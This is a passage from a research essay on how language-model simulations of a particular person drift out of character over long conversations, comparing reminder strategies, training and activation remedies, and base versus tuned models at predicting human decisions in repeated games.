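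| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, when needed | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole description, when needed | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, when needed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

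Reminding the student only after it had drifted was not clearly better than reminding it on a fixed schedule, even though it usually led to more reminders. Leins and colleagues suggest that this kind of method can act only once the drift is large enough to detect. Monitoring was much more useful for deciding what the reminder should contain than for deciding when to give it.

The 87 per cent reduction covers only the decline after the second of the seven ratings. From first rating to last, the score fell by 7.7 points with the specific instructions and by 19.9 without any reminders, a 61 per cent smaller decline. By the researchers' estimated rates, about six of the 7.7 points were lost before any reminder could take effect. A reminder within the first few turns might therefore have helped more than a better one later.

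It's also unclear how much of the decline was unrealistic. A real student who has just described losing a notebook and missing half a lecture might talk about something else for a while, and a judge would then see fewer symptoms. The experiment didn't include real students for comparison. The specific instructions pushed each simulation back towards its own first few replies, which may have been exaggerated.

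The same kind of monitor could harm a deliberation. If Ruth had good reason to change her view of the death penalty, a reminder that she opposes it would undo the deliberation. A safer reminder would cover her biography, her manner and the way she usually weighs evidence. When she changes her mind, the description should include her new view and her reasons.

Reminders for a base model would have to be part of the document. An interviewer could read Ruth's own words back to her, or a notebook could include a letter she really wrote. Unlike an instruction to stay in character, this would add real evidence of who is speaking, but none of these studies tried it with a base model.

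Other remedies change how the model reads or learns:

- Li and colleagues increased the network's attention to the opening as it generated each reply. This gave a better balance between following the instruction and performing well on other tasks than repeating the instruction before every message.
- Luo and Laban relabelled the conversation for each speaker, so that its own lines appeared under "self" and the other speaker's under "partner". Drift fell in all three tuned models they tested, and human checkers found no remaining cases of one speaker echoing the other. A base model's transcript already has a name on every line, so it may have less to gain.
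- In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers rewarded models during training for staying consistent with their persona. Leins and colleagues report that this cut inconsistency by more than 55 per cent. Applied to Ruth, such a reward could produce someone who never changes her mind.
- Lu and colleagues stopped a model's internal activity from moving too far from the Assistant. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent without making the model less capable, but it would hold a simulated Ruth close to the Assistant. Holding her close to Ruth would require finding a direction that represents her.

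### What is known about base models

A search found no direct test of whether a base model can keep imitating one real person throughout a long text it writes. Kang and colleagues warn that base models can lose a speaker's long-term intentions, but they tested only single turns, so they couldn't measure this. The nearest evidence is that narrators in the Berkeley life stories sometimes contradicted themselves within ten answers.

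The training data may be part of the difficulty. Kang and colleagues point out that most recorded dialogue is short or consists of messages sent hours apart. Online diaries, however, can follow one person for months or years, and the team is exploring simulated daily entries as a way to model how people change. This supports having Ruth write in a notebook.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) studied how models respond to text they wrote themselves. It measured entropy, which is 0 when a model is certain of the next fragment and rises as more fragments become plausible. The tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text, the latter equivalent to choosing among about six equally likely fragments. Tuned models were also more certain when reading their own replies than other models' replies to the same questions.

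The base models showed almost none of this. The base version of another model, OLMo-3-32B, was no more certain when reading its own text than when reading text by other models. The mixture formula predicts this.

The researchers also had base Llama continue web pages at different temperatures. Temperature controls how strongly the program favours the most probable fragments, and a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 1, entropy stayed about level as the text grew. At lower temperatures it fell, so the writing became steadily more predictable, and at a high temperature it rose.

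A temperature close to 1 is therefore probably best for simulating Ruth with a base model. People often lower it to get more sensible text, but that could also remove what is distinctive about her. However, steady entropy doesn't show that Ruth is still the speaker, because the model could switch from her to another retired judge without the text becoming any more or less predictable.

The strongest evidence in favour of base models comes from games. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their tuned versions at predicting 10,050 decisions by real people. In the persuasion game, for example, a seller knows whether a product is good, tells the buyer something about it, and profits from every sale. Over 20 rounds, the buyer learns how far to trust the seller. The researchers gave each model the game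 so far and compared the probability it assigned to each choice with what the person did. The table shows how often each version's predictions correlated better with people's choices, leaving out pairs of models that failed basic checks.

| Task | Base version better | Tuned version better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion over 20 rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
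| Repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma | 81 | 13 |
| Similar games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choosing between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The difference seems to come from the history of the game. In the first round of bargaining, before there was any history, the tuned version won 61 comparisons to 32. From the second round on, the base version won 82 to 4. Prompt format doesn't explain this, because base models still won about five times as often when both versions received the same plain text.

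Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning moves a model's predictions towards behaviour that people approve of and that textbooks recommend. Tuned models predict single decisions well, since people stay fairly close to the textbook answer there. Over several rounds, people retaliate, return favours and hold grudges, and base models predict this behaviour better than tuned models do.

Base models do better once there is a history to read, which is encouraging for long simulations. But that history recorded decisions the person had really made, while a simulated Ruth's history would consist mostly of the model's own guesses about her. In the study, the models also predicted single choices by anonymous players, so the results can't show whether a base model would keep one player's character through a whole game it generated itself.

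The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run on someone who has kept a diary for years and agrees to take part. A base model reads the first year, then writes the next 50 pages. Another copy instead reads 50 pages that the person wrote over the same period. Both then predict how the person answered a set of questions at the end of that period. The difference in their accuracy would show how much a model loses by relying on its own text. Repeating the comparison at 10, 100 and 200 pages would show whether the loss keeps growing.

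### Fifty steps at 95 per cent

Suppose that at each step of a deliberation, a simulation of Ruth has a 95 per cent chance of doing something she might have done, and that the steps are independent. The chance that it completes 50 steps without an error, meaning something she would not have done, is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8 per cent. It will more likely than not make its first error by the 14th step. To have a 90 per cent chance of completing all 50 steps without an error, it would need to be right 99.8 per cent of the time.

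These figures would be too pessimistic if the simulation could recover. Suppose that after departing from Ruth's character, it has a 20 per cent chance of returning at each step. Over a long deliberation, it would then be in character about 80 per cent of the time (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05)).

Some evidence suggests that a persona can recover after drifting. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in how Assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10 per cent of the change from the previous reply. They conclude that how Assistant-like a model is depends more on the latest message than on how Assistant-like it was earlier. A good question might therefore bring Ruth back. Some simulated council and board members also became easier to recognise as their meetings went on. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which drift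 levelled off, although their own students were still declining at the end of 28 turns.

Errors can also make further errors more likely, because each one stays in the text as evidence that someone else is speaking. In an argument, even one error can lead to a conclusion the real person would reject. Suppose that at step 5 the simulated Ruth concedes that campaign donations never influence elected judges, which the real Ruth would not accept. She might then reason exactly as Ruth would for the next 45 steps and still reach a conclusion Ruth would reject. A reminder at step 20 could restore her bluntness, but it would not remove the concession from the notebook.

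So the simulation's voice may recover while its conclusion stays wrong, and a measure of style would not detect the error. Researchers could check for this by restarting the deliberation several times from just before each major concession. If the conclusion changes whenever the concession does, they should ask Ruth whether she would have made that concession.
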